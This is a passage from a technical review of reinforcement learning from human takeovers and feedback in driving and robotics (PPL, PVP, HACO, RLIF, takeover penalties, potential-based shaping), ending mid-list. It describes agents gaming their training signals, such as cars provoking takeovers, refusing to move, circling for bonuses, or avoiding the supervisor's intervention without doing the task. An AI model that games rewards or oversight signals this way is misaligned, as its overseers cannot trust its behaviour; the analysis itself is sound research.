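Every ten steps, or once a second, the program predicts where the car would go if it kept repeating its proposed action. It draws this path on the supervisor's screen, and the supervisor decides whether to take over for the next ten steps. On each step of a takeover, the algorithm then does three things:

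1. It stores the state and the human's action for behaviour cloning.
2. It asks the policy what it would have done and predicts the next L states if the car did that repeatedly.
3. It records that the human's action is better than the proposed one, both in the current state and in each of the L predicted states.

With L = 4, each overridden step produces five preference pairs, so a ten-step takeover yields 50. The algorithm stores nothing from steps the human does not override.

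The loss for the policy is

−log σ(β [log π(a_h | s̃) − log π(a_n | s̃)]) − log π(a_h | s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is 0.1. The first term averages over the preference pairs, whose state s̃ may be real or predicted, and the second averages over the steps the human drove.

Suppose that in a predicted state nearer the van, the policy steers left with probability 0.2, goes straight on with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.2. The natural logarithm of 0.2 minus that of 0.6 is −1.10. Multiplying by 0.1 gives −0.110, so σ(−0.110) is 0.473 and the preference loss is 0.75. The network usually gives each action a score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. In that case, one update with a step size of 1 raises the score of "left" by 0.053 and lowers that of "straight on" by the same amount. The probability of "left" rises from 0.200 to 0.215,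 and that of "straight on" falls from 0.600 to 0.581.

Braking also becomes slightly more likely, at 0.204, though neither the human nor the car suggested it. The preference term compares only two actions, so it can shrink when the policy moves away from the rejected action, even if the probability goes to a third one. The cloning term limits this drift by directly raising the probability of the human's action. In a state with the same three probabilities, it would raise the score of "left" by 0.8, which is 15 times as much as the preference term does. PPL therefore pushes the policy strongly towards the human's action in states where the human took it, and only weakly in predicted states.

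The ablations show that PPL needs both terms. They used a trained network in place of the human supervisor, and 10,000 steps of driving.

| Version of PPL | Test success |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.81 |
| Cloning only | 0.42 |
| Preferences only | 0.04 |
| Cloning a_h in the predicted states as well, without comparisons | 0.36 |
| Random action in place of the human's | 0.45 |
| Random action in place of the rejected one | 0.38 |

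The last three rows are all close to cloning alone, and the differences among these four may well be chance. The predicted states helped only when the algorithm used both actions. This makes sense, since the human never saw those states and would not necessarily have done the same thing there. Going left can still be better than going straight on in a state where the human would no longer choose left.

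The predictions can be crude. PPL reached 0.78 with a simple geometric model of the car that treated all other traffic as stationary, compared with 0.81 when the simulator calculated the path.

### Why four steps

How far ahead should the algorithm apply the correction? The PPL paper proves an upper limit on the gap between the human's expected return J(π_h) and the car's, J(πₙ):

J(π_h) − J(πₙ) ≤ U/(1 − γ) · { √[(ε + 4(βM + log 2) δ_pref) / 2β + βM²/8] + 2 δ_dist }

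U is the most that the choice of a single action can change the return if the human drives from then on. M limits how much the log-probabilities of two actions can differ under either policy, and ε is the amount by which the car's preference loss exceeds the human's. The other two quantities depend on L:

- δ_pref is the preference error. It measures how far the recorded pairs of actions differ from those that the human and the car would really produce in the predicted states.
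- δ_dist is the distribution shift. It measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the car visits when it drives alone.

Both run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap.

With a small L, the preference data cover little beyond the states where the human took over, so δ_dist is large. A larger L brings in more of the states that the car would reach by itself. But the human chose the action for the original state, and it fits later states less and less well, so δ_pref grows with L. A slight left turn that is right when the van is 20 metres away may be useless at two metres, where the human would brake hard. In MetaDrive, success rose as L went from 2 to 4 steps (0.4 seconds of driving) and then declined. The best value depends on the task, and the paper used 6 for a robot arm fitting a metal ring over a peg.

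The bound explains the direction of these effects but not their size. With β = 0.1, M = 1 (no action is more than 2.7 times as likely as any other) and perfect optimization (ε = 0), the square root exceeds 1 once δ_pref is a little over 6%. It is meant to limit the average distance between the two policies, but that distance can't exceed 1 in any case. The formula therefore can't predict that 4 is better than 3 or 5, and the PPL team had to find that out by experiment.

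### When the supervisor fails to notice

All three methods assume that the human's action is right. HACO and PVP also learn from steps where the human did not intervene. The PVP paper states that "lack of intervention indicates alignment with human preferences", and the PVP4Real paper calls the agent's actions on these steps "human-compatible". Neither HACO nor PVP copies these actions outright. The actions instead receive whatever value spreads back from later steps, which is a weaker form of approval but can still be mistaken.

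PVP's critic can't distinguish a supervisor's lapse of attention from consent, because both leave the same record. Suppose the car passes a cyclist much too closely while the supervisor is looking in the mirror. Nothing happens, and three steps later the supervisor takes over for an unrelated reason, such as a red light. With a tabular critic and γ = 0.9, PVP's value for the close pass tends towards 0.73. If the supervisor had been looking and had steered wide, the close pass would have had a target of −1.

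An unnoticed crash is treated almost as leniently as the close pass. If the crash ends the episode, the target is 0, because there is no next state and no reward. That is higher than the −1 for a small mistake that the human caught in time. PPL would store nothing for the crash or the close pass, so it would not learn to favor or avoid the close pass.

Peng and colleagues do allow for lapses in their safety analysis. They prove that the discounted number of undesired actions during training is at most

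(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the share of steps on which the car does something undesired and the human misses it, ε is now the probability that the human's own action is wrong, and ψ is the share of steps the human drives. With κ and ε both at 1%, ψ at 37% and γ at 0.99, the limit is 1.37 out of a possible 100. If ψ falls to 5% as the car improves, the limit is 1.05, almost all of it from undesired actions the human misses. The limit applies only during training, while the human is on board, and doesn't cover what the car does later with values learned from the human's mistakes.

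The PPL ablations don't show how learning is affected when a supervisor misses a problem. Their artificial supervisor took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow, so the path was acceptable whenever the supervisor did nothing. PVP's ablations used real people, but the paper did not measure how often they missed a problem.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the assumption that silence means approval. A person supervised a car in a simple motorway simulator and sometimes reacted too late or waited to see if the car would recover. The comparison included Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which treats silence as approval more strongly than PVP does, by assigning low cost to uncorrected states. Zhu and colleagues made EIL more cautious by exempting the 30 steps before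 each takeover. Even so, the car drove faster with EIL than with any other method in the comparison, and all its test drives ended in a crash or some other violation, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, which ignores uncorrected steps.

This is strong evidence that treating non-intervention as approval can do harm, but not that it always does. EIL failed less often than HG-DAgger on a roundabout (30% versus 36%), and the two were about equal at a junction. Zhu and colleagues did not test HACO or PVP.

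In Learning from Delayed Interventions, the supervisor rates afterwards how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash already under way or impossible to prevent. The method then learns a cost function by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover must have a higher cost than an uncorrected one, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. The absence of a takeover is therefore weaker evidence of good driving when the supervisor is inattentive. On the motorway, 34% of test drives failed, compared with 50% when the method did not use extra drives without a supervisor, whose crashes the program labelled automatically.

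### What a takeover is evidence of

There is also evidence against the other assumption, that the human's action is right. Li and colleagues noticed that HACO's cars drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. The human supervisors usually braked to rescue the car, and the car learned to brake. Li, Wang and colleagues make a similar point about drivers who stay behind a slow vehicle when they could overtake.

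Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, measured what people do when they correct a robot. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, producing about 200,000 steps. Judged by values from a separately trained expert policy, the robot's proposed action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. Interventions instead came after steps in which the robot had stopped making progress. The corrections were also worse than human demonstrations of the task and often followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. If drivers behave similarly, PVP will often assign −1 to an action that was no worse than usual and +1 to one that was merely acceptable. But a driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a collision may well be responding to a single action, so the finding may apply better when a car is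 making too little progress than when it swerves.

Their method, Q-OIL, treats the human's action as a suggestion worth exploring. It adds a bonus b to the reward for each overridden step, and it prevents this bonus from spreading. One critic learns the task reward alone. A second critic, which guides the policy, learns

reward + b · I + γ · (the first critic's value of the next step)

With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, a single critic would credit the step before the takeover with an extra 0.9, reinforcing the behaviour that made the human step in. Using two critics removes this extra credit. PVP has the same problem with its +1, but this solution is harder to apply there. Q-OIL can stop the bonus from spreading because it still has a task reward to spread. In PVP the human's labels are the only source of value, and PVP succeeded in only 22% of tests when they weren't spread.

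Two other papers from November 2026 reinterpret the steps just before a takeover. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm. Wang and Fitzgerald assume only that a correction is better than what the robot had planned, much as in PPL. They also assume that the uncorrected steps leading up to it either get steadily worse or improve up to some point and then get worse. These assumptions helped predict when people would intervene, but the study did not train a policy with them.

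In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to takeovers from production cars, where drivers intervene too late or for no good reason. They treat the six seconds of driving before each takeover as a negative example. They generate alternatives by moving the human's correction earlier or varying the car's own plans, and train a network to score both the alternatives and the recorded driving. An alternative replaces the recorded driving only if it scores clearly higher, so the method doesn't assume that either the human or the car was right. In reconstructed traffic scenes, this raised the success rate from 71% to 82%, compared with 75% for copying the recorded driving.

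## Penalising the car for being overridden

A takeover usually improves the next few seconds of driving. If an algorithm credits the car with that improvement, the car learns to cause takeovers. Most methods therefore penalise takeovers, although a badly chosen penalty can stop the car from driving at all.

The clearest case is the reward of +1 for every step the supervisor drives, which Peng and colleagues tried and abandoned. With γ = 0.99, a car that misbehaves so badly that the supervisor never lets go gets a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, while a car that drives perfectly gets 0. More training cannot fix this, because constant misbehaviour is the best policy under that reward.

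HACO doesn't explicitly reward takeovers, but its proxy value rises wherever the supervisor has driven. That is why the car headed for the edge of the road when Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost. Tested without a supervisor, the car trained this way averaged a return of 85, compared with 349 for full HACO.

How large should the penalty be? On the bend described earlier, the supervisor's rescue from a skid is worth 8, or 8 − p if each takeover costs p. The fast approach is then worth

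½ × 10 + ½ × (8 − p) = 9 − p/2

The car takes the slow approach, which earns 6, once the penalty p exceeds 6. With a smaller penalty it still goes fast, and it will crash in half its bends if it has to drive alone before it has learned to brake. At p = 108 the fast approach is worth −45, exactly what it would earn without a supervisor if the car held course in every skid. This penalty cancels out the supervisor's help because it equals the difference between the reward for the rescue (8) and the reward for the accident it prevented (−100). On a real road nobody observes the prevented accident, so designers have to guess how large this penalty is.

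### Four penalties

The earliest of these methods was developed for drones. In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) subtracted 5 from the reward at every overridden step, so longer takeovers led to a larger total penalty. A drone flying towards its goal at the ideal speed received 7 per step, so an overridden step at that speed still had a net reward of 2.

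They used PPO, which cannot ordinarily learn from a supervisor's actions, so they treated the mixture of drone and supervisor as the policy being trained. The supervisor's part of the mixture does not depend on the drone's network, so the policy update leaves out the overridden steps. The penalties still lower the estimated value of the steps before a takeover, so the drone learns to avoid what led to it. It does not learn what to do in the situations where the supervisor takes over, so a second version also clones the supervisor's actions on the overridden steps.

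Wang and colleagues compared the two versions in simulation, with a program acting as the supervisor. With the supervisor on, the version without cloning flew acceptably. Without the supervisor, in ten unfamiliar scenes, it collided on 42% of flights, compared with 22.5% for ordinary PPO, which had learned from actual collisions in training. The version with cloning had no collisions. On the bend, the penalty alone would discourage going fast but would not teach the car to brake. The team also trained a real drone, but for safety they never tested it without a supervisor.

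In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) penalise only the first step of each takeover. They reason that the supervisor is responsible for the states that follow, so the car should not be penalised for them. Their method, PHIL-TD3, builds on the off-policy algorithm TD3 and uses a designed reward of 10 for completing the task and −10 for a crash. The takeover penalty is also −10, so a single takeover cancels the reward for finishing.

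PHIL-TD3 stores this penalty with the executed action, which is the supervisor's. On the bend, with p = 10, braking in a skid is recorded as worth 8 − 10 = −2. If the critic's estimate for the untried action, holding course, is 0, the critic now rates holding course above braking. The policy can still learn to brake, because on overridden steps it trains only by cloning the supervisor and ignores the critic. The penalty also interferes with replay. PHIL-TD3 replays a human step more often when the critic rates the supervisor's action above the car's, and the penalty lowers the rating of the supervisor's action at the moment the supervisor steps in.

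Wu and colleagues also rebuilt two older methods on TD3, both with the penalty: Intervention Aided RL, which clones the supervisor, and HIRL, which does not. Wang and colleagues had found a large gap between cloning and not cloning, but here the results were close. On a 21-metre left turn, the cars averaged 20.4 metres with cloning and 20.9 without. On an 80-metre stretch of congested motorway, they averaged 79.3 metres with cloning and 76.3 without. One likely reason is that an off-policy critic learns from the supervisor's steps instead of discarding them. The tasks were also easier, since the car controlled only the pedals in one and only the steering in the other.

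HACO too charges only for the first step of a takeover, but the cost depends on how far the proposed action aₙ points away from the supervisor's action a_h:

C = 1 − (aₙ · a_h) / (‖aₙ‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so C runs from 0 to 2. Each action is a pair of numbers, with steering first and the pedals second. If the car proposes to accelerate, (0, 0.5), and the supervisor brakes, (0, −0.5), C is 2. If the car proposes to steer slightly left, (−0.2, 0.5), and the supervisor steers slightly right, (0.2, 0.5), C is only 0.28, even if a cyclist is on the left. The formula also ignores the strength of an action. If the car proposes to brake gently and the supervisor brakes hard, C is 0, although the difference could decide whether the car stops in time.

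A second critic learns the expected total of these costs, using the Bellman equation with C in place of the reward, and the policy maximizes the proxy value minus this total. The cost therefore spreads to earlier steps, unlike PVP's −1. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at the takeover counts as 0.90 ten steps earlier.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses overrides as the only source of reward. It labels the car's last action before a takeover with −1 and all other steps with 0, then runs an ordinary off-policy algorithm. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake at the last moment rather than to avoid such situations. RLIF relies on the supervisor to take over at the right moment, but not to choose the right action afterwards. On the bend, a takeover immediately follows going fast half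 the time, so going fast gets −0.5 on average and going slowly gets 0.

| Method | Penalised step | Action that carries the penalty | Size | Other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Aided RL | every overridden step | the car's earlier actions, through their values | 5 | progress, speed |
| PHIL-TD3 | first step of the takeover | the supervisor's | 10 | finishing, crashes, speed or smooth steering |
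| HACO | first step of the takeover | the proposed one | 0 to 2 | none |
| RLIF | last step before the takeover | the car's last executed one | 1 | none |

### The car that never set off

When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine with a constant cost of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay at its starting point. It completed no test drives and earned an average return of 23.

They blame the supervisor's late reactions. Suppose the car drifts towards the verge and the supervisor takes half a second to respond. By then the car may already be steering back, and the constant cost penalises it for the right action. If this happens often, the car cannot learn which actions lead to takeovers, and it comes to expect a penalty however it drives. The cosine cost reduces this problem because it is almost zero when the car is already doing what the supervisor does.

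This is plausible, but a constant penalty could produce the same behaviour even with a supervisor who reacts instantly. Suppose a normal drive includes four takeovers over small steering differences like the one above. At 1 each, the penalties total 4, ignoring discounting. A car that stands still until the supervisor takes over and drives the whole route is penalised only 1. With the cosine penalty, the four corrections total 1.1 and braking while the supervisor accelerates is penalised 2, so the car does better by driving. Li and colleagues ran this ablation once and did not vary the supervisor's reaction time, so either or both explanations could be right.

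HACO is especially prone to this failure because it has no reward for progress. The car's only incentive to leave its starting point is its learned preference for the supervisor's actions. In PHIL-TD3, by contrast, when the car controls its own pedals, it loses reward at every step it stays parked because it is below the target speed.

### Avoiding takeovers is not the same as driving well

RLIF has no reward for progress either, so its results depend on when the supervisor intervenes. Luo and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using one program to supply the corrections and another to trigger them. The second program compared the value of the robot's proposed action with that of the corrector's, and if the corrector's was clearly better, it called for a takeover with 95% probability.

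On a walking task with a reference score of 100, RLIF trained a robot to score 103 using a corrector that scored 20 by itself. HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, reached 12. RLIF reached 19 when the takeovers came at random times, so it clearly learned from their timing. The score also depended on the quality of the judge that decided when to take over. It fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34 as Luo and colleagues trained the judge on progressively worse data.

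The results on a hopping task are less clear. RLIF averaged 91 with random takeovers and 109 with well-timed ones. Random penalties contain no information about the task, so most of the 91 must have come from something else, probably the 50 expert runs Luo and colleagues put in the replay buffer at the start. With a real person supervising a robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 tests. Luo and colleagues did not test RLIF on cars.

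They also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V ≤ min{V* − V_judge, V* − V_driver} + δε/(1 − γ)

Here V* is the best achievable return and V is the learned policy's return. V_judge is the return of the driving the supervisor has in mind as a standard, and V_driver is the return of the supervisor's own driving. A supervisor who can recognise perfect driving therefore makes the first term zero, however badly they drive. In the second term, δ is the loss of return the supervisor tolerates before stepping in, and ε is the larger of two shares of states, those where the learned policy departs from the standard and those where it departs from the supervisor's own driving.

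That last definition weakens the result. Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no return can exceed 100. If δ is 1 and the policy differs from the supervisor's in 5% of states, the second term is 5. But a policy that has become better than a poor supervisor may differ from that supervisor's in almost every state. The second term then approaches 100, which makes the limit uninformative unless the supervisor steps in at much smaller mistakes. The proof is therefore weakest in the case RLIF was designed for, and the experiments are better evidence.

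Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that RLIF can fail when the supervisor is less demanding. They trained a simulated spacecraft to land, with a supervisor who stopped it only if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by keeping the spacecraft away from the ground, so it never landed.

Their analysis describes each policy by the share of time it spends on every combination of state and action. The takeover rate is a weighted average of these shares. The possible sets of shares form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the lowest takeover rate make up one of its faces. If the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, the face shrinks to a single point, and avoiding takeovers is the same as solving the task. The face is large and includes many useless policies if the supervisor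 objects to only one dangerous action. For example, if the supervisor steps in only during skids on the bend, driving slowly and parking are both on the face, and the takeover penalty doesn't distinguish between them. Because the underlying algorithm also rewards variety, RLIF picks the most random behaviour that avoids takeovers.

Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from a policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task, such as one cloned from demonstrations, and penalise the new policy for straying from it. A small penalty has the same effect as using log π₀(a | s) as the reward among policies that avoid takeovers, where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose π₀ drives slowly with probability 0.9 and parks with probability 0.1. Driving slowly then gets a reward of −0.11 and parking gets −2.30, so the car drives. They prove that a policy trained with this method, RIFT, never has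 a higher takeover rate than the starting policy if the optimisation succeeds. In the lander experiment, RIFT did land. The guarantee covers only takeovers, and a starting policy that preferred parking would push the new policy towards parking.

### Does the penalty change the best policy?

Wu and colleagues argue that their penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as the supervisor always takes over when the next state would be unacceptable. Their proof uses potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

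The proof sets Φ to −10/γ in unacceptable states and 0 in all others. Entering an unacceptable state then adds γ × (−10/γ) − 0 = −10, which is the takeover penalty. The proof treats the shaping term as zero at every other step, but when the car leaves an unacceptable state, the term is 0 + 10/γ, or about +10.5 with the paper's γ of 0.95. This bonus is slightly larger than the penalty, and PHIL-TD3 never adds it to the reward.

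On the bend, which has no discounting, a car with the refund would lose p on entering the skid and regain it after braking, so the fast approach would be worth 9 for any p. Without the refund, it is worth 9 − p/2, so the best plan changes from fast to slow once p exceeds 6. The theorem therefore does not apply to the algorithm. If it did, the penalty could not permanently discourage takeovers, which is its purpose.

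The proof also treats the state after a takeover begins as unacceptable. But the supervisor takes over to prevent an unacceptable state, and if they succeed, the car never enters one. The shaping term would then be zero, so there would be no penalty. Wu and colleagues exempt the later steps of a takeover from the penalty because, they say, those states are not unfavourable.

The theorem requires a human supervisor whose judgement of each state never changes. The researchers concede that this consistency is hard to maintain, because people tire, differ from one another and cannot classify camera images exactly.

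The penalty does leave the best policy under the designed reward unchanged if that policy never triggers a takeover. The policy then never incurs the penalty, which can only lower the returns of other policies. On the bend, this requires a supervisor who sees the car start to skid and waits to find out whether it will brake. A supervisor who grabs the wheel in every skid keeps penalising a car that no longer needs help. Wang and colleagues noticed that, in practice, the program supervising the drone sometimes took over when the drone could have avoided the obstacle by itself.

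### Whether the caution lasts

If the supervisor does wait and the car has learned to brake, going fast is now worth 9 even without a supervisor, so the penalty is no longer needed and the car should speed up. But a car that takes every bend slowly does not skid, and its replay buffer still contains the old, penalised rescues.

How long the car stays cautious depends on which action carries the penalty. If the penalty is attached to the proposed action, holding course, a single skid in which the car brakes by itself can end the caution, because braking then has its own value of 8 and the fast approach returns to 9. If the penalty is attached to the executed action, as in PHIL-TD3, the buffer contains some braking records worth 8 − p and others worth 8. When the algorithm samples them uniformly, the critic's value for braking settles at 8 − pf, where f is the share of these records with a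 penalty. The car then prefers the fast approach again only when pf falls below 6.

With ten penalised rescues in the buffer and p = 10, this takes seven skids without a takeover. With p = 100, equal to the penalty for a crash in this example, it takes 157. If the car explores the fast approach in one bend out of 20 and skids on half of those attempts, it needs about 280 bends with p = 10 and 6,280 with p = 100. A large penalty protects the car while it is incompetent, but it also delays the discovery that the car no longer needs rescuing.

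The trained policies show signs of caution. Wang and colleagues' drone kept farther from obstacles than one trained with PPO. HACO's cars drove slowly, which may be another sign, although their supervisors' habit of braking could also explain it. Neither study tested whether the caution wore off with more training.

One way to avoid the problem is to penalise something other than the policy for the help. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate scheduler to decide whether a robot arm's learned policy or one of two automatic helpers should be in control. The scheduler is penalised for each use of a helper, while the policy trains on the task reward alone. At regular intervals, the scheduler must leave the policy in control for a set number of steps. These unassisted periods become longer if, several times in a row, the arm makes enough progress along a demonstrated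 path without straying. They become shorter if it strays or a safety stop occurs.

Over five tasks, the arm succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the best earlier methods, and people had to intervene in under 1% of the training. The automatic helpers account for much of the drop in human work, so these figures do not measure the value of the unassisted periods alone. During those periods, Lin and colleagues kept a person ready to stop the arm, which is easier than catching a car in a skid. Similar tests with a car would have to take place in a simulator, or where the supervisor can wait to see how the car responds and still have time to correct it.

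## Adding human judgement to the reward function

A takeover penalty is one kind of reward supplement, a term based on human judgement that is added to the designed reward. Supervisors can also rate driving as good or bad without touching the wheel. An algorithm can add these ratings, known as evaluative feedback, to the designed reward, use them in place of it, or leave the reward alone and use them to change the policy directly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods along these lines and points out that the standard guarantee about harmless rewards applies directly only to methods that add to the designed reward.

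TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, replaces the reward with a model that learns to predict how a person would rate each action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Deep TAMER does the same with a deep network that works from screen images. COACH uses ratings to adjust the policy directly rather than as a reward, making the rated action more probable after praise and less probable after criticism.

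*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) adds a bonus learned from human ratings to the game's reward. A person watches replays of an Atari game and rates actions and states as good or bad, or skips them when unsure. A network with ten output branches learns from these ratings. The agent then receives an extra 0.2 for taking the action the network considers best and 0.1 for reaching a state it considers good, unless the branches disagree too much. In Bowling, the agent averaged 187 over five runs, 21% above a human expert, while an ordinary deep Q-learning agent scored 70.5. Deep TAMER had reached about 180 without using the game's own score, so most of the gain in this game probably came from the ratings.

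A bonus that the agent can collect at every step is risky because it can add up to more than a reward from the game. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 per step is worth 20 in total, while FRESH caps any single reward from the game at 1. Xiao and colleagues warn that an agent with too little feedback may go round in circles, and they penalise it whenever two successive images are almost the same.

### Praise that fades as the car improves

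Suppose that in some state, smooth steering leads to a return of 6 and jerky steering to a return of 2. A beginner car that steers each way half the time averages 4. A supervisor who rates actions relative to what the car usually does gives smooth steering +2. Once the car always steers smoothly, its average is 6, and the supervisor rates smooth steering 0.

MacGlashan and colleagues, who developed COACH, found that people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy. A reward function can't represent this dependence, because it has to give the same number whenever the state, action and next state are the same. The advantage can, because it is the value of an action minus the average value of what the policy currently does. They therefore designed COACH to treat each rating as an advantage.

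Treating the ratings as a reward makes the value of good driving depend on continued praise. With γ = 0.9, praise of +2 at every step gives smooth driving a value of 20. When the praise stops, the value falls towards 0, even though the car is driving better than before. If the supervisor still praises recoveries but overlooks the slow drifts that precede them, the car can earn more by drifting and recovering than by staying in its lane.

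Xiao and colleagues accept that a person's standards may change during training, but they train each update of the feedback network on all the marks collected so far. The network therefore learns from a mixture of old and new judgements of an action that was good for a beginner but is now mediocre.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewarding progress seems harmless, but it can make circling pay. Suppose a car is on a roundabout 100 metres from its destination. It earns one point for every metre it gets closer, loses nothing for moving away, and gets 10 points for arriving. If it drives straight there, it collects at most 110. Each lap of the roundabout takes ten steps and brings the car 20 metres closer, then 20 metres farther away. Even if all 20 points come at the end of the lap, circling for ever is worth, with γ = 0.99,

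20 × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + …) ≈ 189

The best policy under this reward never leaves the roundabout. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist, given a bonus for progress, rode in circles instead of reaching its goal. MetaDrive's standard reward prevents this by penalising the car for every metre it drives in the wrong direction.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the result that Wu and colleagues relied on for their takeover penalty: potential-based shaping cannot change the best policy. The added bonus is

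F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ can be any fixed function of the state. The proof adds up the bonuses over a drive through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the car arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the drive ends, the designer sets Φ to 0 in the final state. If it never ends, γᵀ shrinks to 0, and the last term vanishes as long as Φ is bounded. The total is −Φ(s₀) in both cases. The policy doesn't affect where the drive begins, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

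The same sum can start from any state and first action, and the best achievable action values then become Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

On the roundabout, let Φ be minus the distance to the destination, so that it starts at −100. The first lap now earns a bonus of 0.904 × (−100) + 100 = 9.6, the second 8.6, and all the laps together 100. Driving straight to the destination also earns a bonus of 0 + 100 = 100, so the 10 points for arriving make it the better choice.

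The form is also necessary in general. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can rule this out from knowledge of the particular task. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless too.)

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers which policy is best in the end, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will learn that policy quickly or safely. Suppose the car runs off the road 50 metres from its destination, which ends the drive. The last step earns 0 + 50 = 50 points, while a metre of progress earns about 1.5. The bonuses over the whole drive still come to 100, but a policy that has barely begun to learn may respond to the large bonus from that single step.

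Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with PPO on small grids, one of which contained a strip of lava that ended the episode. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal more than doubled the number of deaths early in training and didn't speed up learning. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava sped up learning. They also tried a plain progress bonus. An agent could collect about 2.0 in bonuses by moving back and forth between two squares, while reaching the goal earned a reward of less than 1, plus at most 1 in bonuses on the way. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

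Human judgement is awkward to express as a potential, because a potential rates states and a supervisor often objects to an action. In Bowling, FRESH did nearly as well with ratings of actions alone as with ratings of both actions and states, but it did badly with ratings of states alone. A potential can also depend on the action, but to keep the guarantee, the car must then choose the action with the highest sum of learned value and potential.

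A supervisor's judgement changes over time, and so does any network trained on it. Bahrpeyma reports that Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the shaping terms still cancel if each step uses the old state's potential as it was when the car left that state and the new state's potential as it was when the car arrived. A replay buffer makes this easy to get wrong, because the terms no longer cancel if the algorithm recalculates only the second potential in an old record. A 2015 method for turning arbitrary advice into a potential was said to preserve the best policy, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it did not. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged, lets the advice influence which action the agent takes, and gradually reduces that influence to zero.

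### When the best policy should change

Whether this guarantee is desirable depends on what is wrong with the designed reward. If the reward describes good driving but arrives too rarely to learn from, the supplement should only speed up learning, and a potential is the right tool. If the reward leaves something out, the best policy has to change. Suppose that passing a cyclist at 30 centimetres earns the car 2 extra points by saving time, and the reward ignores the gap. With a potential, the close pass would remain the best choice however strongly the supervisor objected. An ordinary penalty for close passes would make it a worse choice than waiting once the penalty exceeded 2 points.

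The published rewards that Knox and colleagues audited have both problems, and the papers often don't distinguish between them. Of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, at least 13 rewarded a way of driving, such as overtaking, steering straight, or keeping away from other vehicles, rather than a result. Of the eight of these that the audit examined closely, none separated its hints from its statement of the task or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy. Only one discussed the harm the hints could do. Its car kept to the middle of a racetrack, as the reward encouraged, instead of taking the fastest line.

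A reward function can also omit something important or count the same thing twice. A reward for progress that leaves out passenger comfort can produce violent acceleration. A reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair bills counts the same damage twice. Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the true reward first, keeping any hints separate, and reporting the car's score on each.

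Even when a reward function has the right terms, people are poor at guessing how large each should be. Suppose a 10-kilometre drive earns a point per metre, or 10,000 points, and a parked car earns 0. For the reward to favour parking over any driving that crashes more than once in a million kilometres, the penalty for a crash must cancel the reward from about 100,000 successful drives, which is about a billion points. MetaDrive's penalty is 5. A supervisor who marks crashes as bad does not indicate how large the penalty should be.

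Knox and colleagues object to tuning a reward until the car behaves well, because the reward may then suit only the algorithm and length of training used to tune it. They make an exception when watching the car changes the designer's idea of good driving.

### Repairing a reward from marked driving

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues set out to automate that kind of repair in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023). Their method, ITERS, starts from a reward that may be faulty and repeats this cycle:

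1. The agent trains for a fixed number of steps, and the program shows the user its ten best episodes according to the current reward.
2. The user marks a short segment of unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong with it. The explanation can point to a feature such as speed, to the actions, or to a rule such as "more than three changes of speed".
3. The program generates 10,000 variants of each marked segment. It keeps what the explanation mentions, apart from a little noise, and randomises the rest.
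4. A network, R_s, learns to predict how many times the user has marked segments like these.
5. Training continues with the reward R_env − λR_s, where R_env is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the correction. (The paper prints a plus sign but describes the term as a penalty.)

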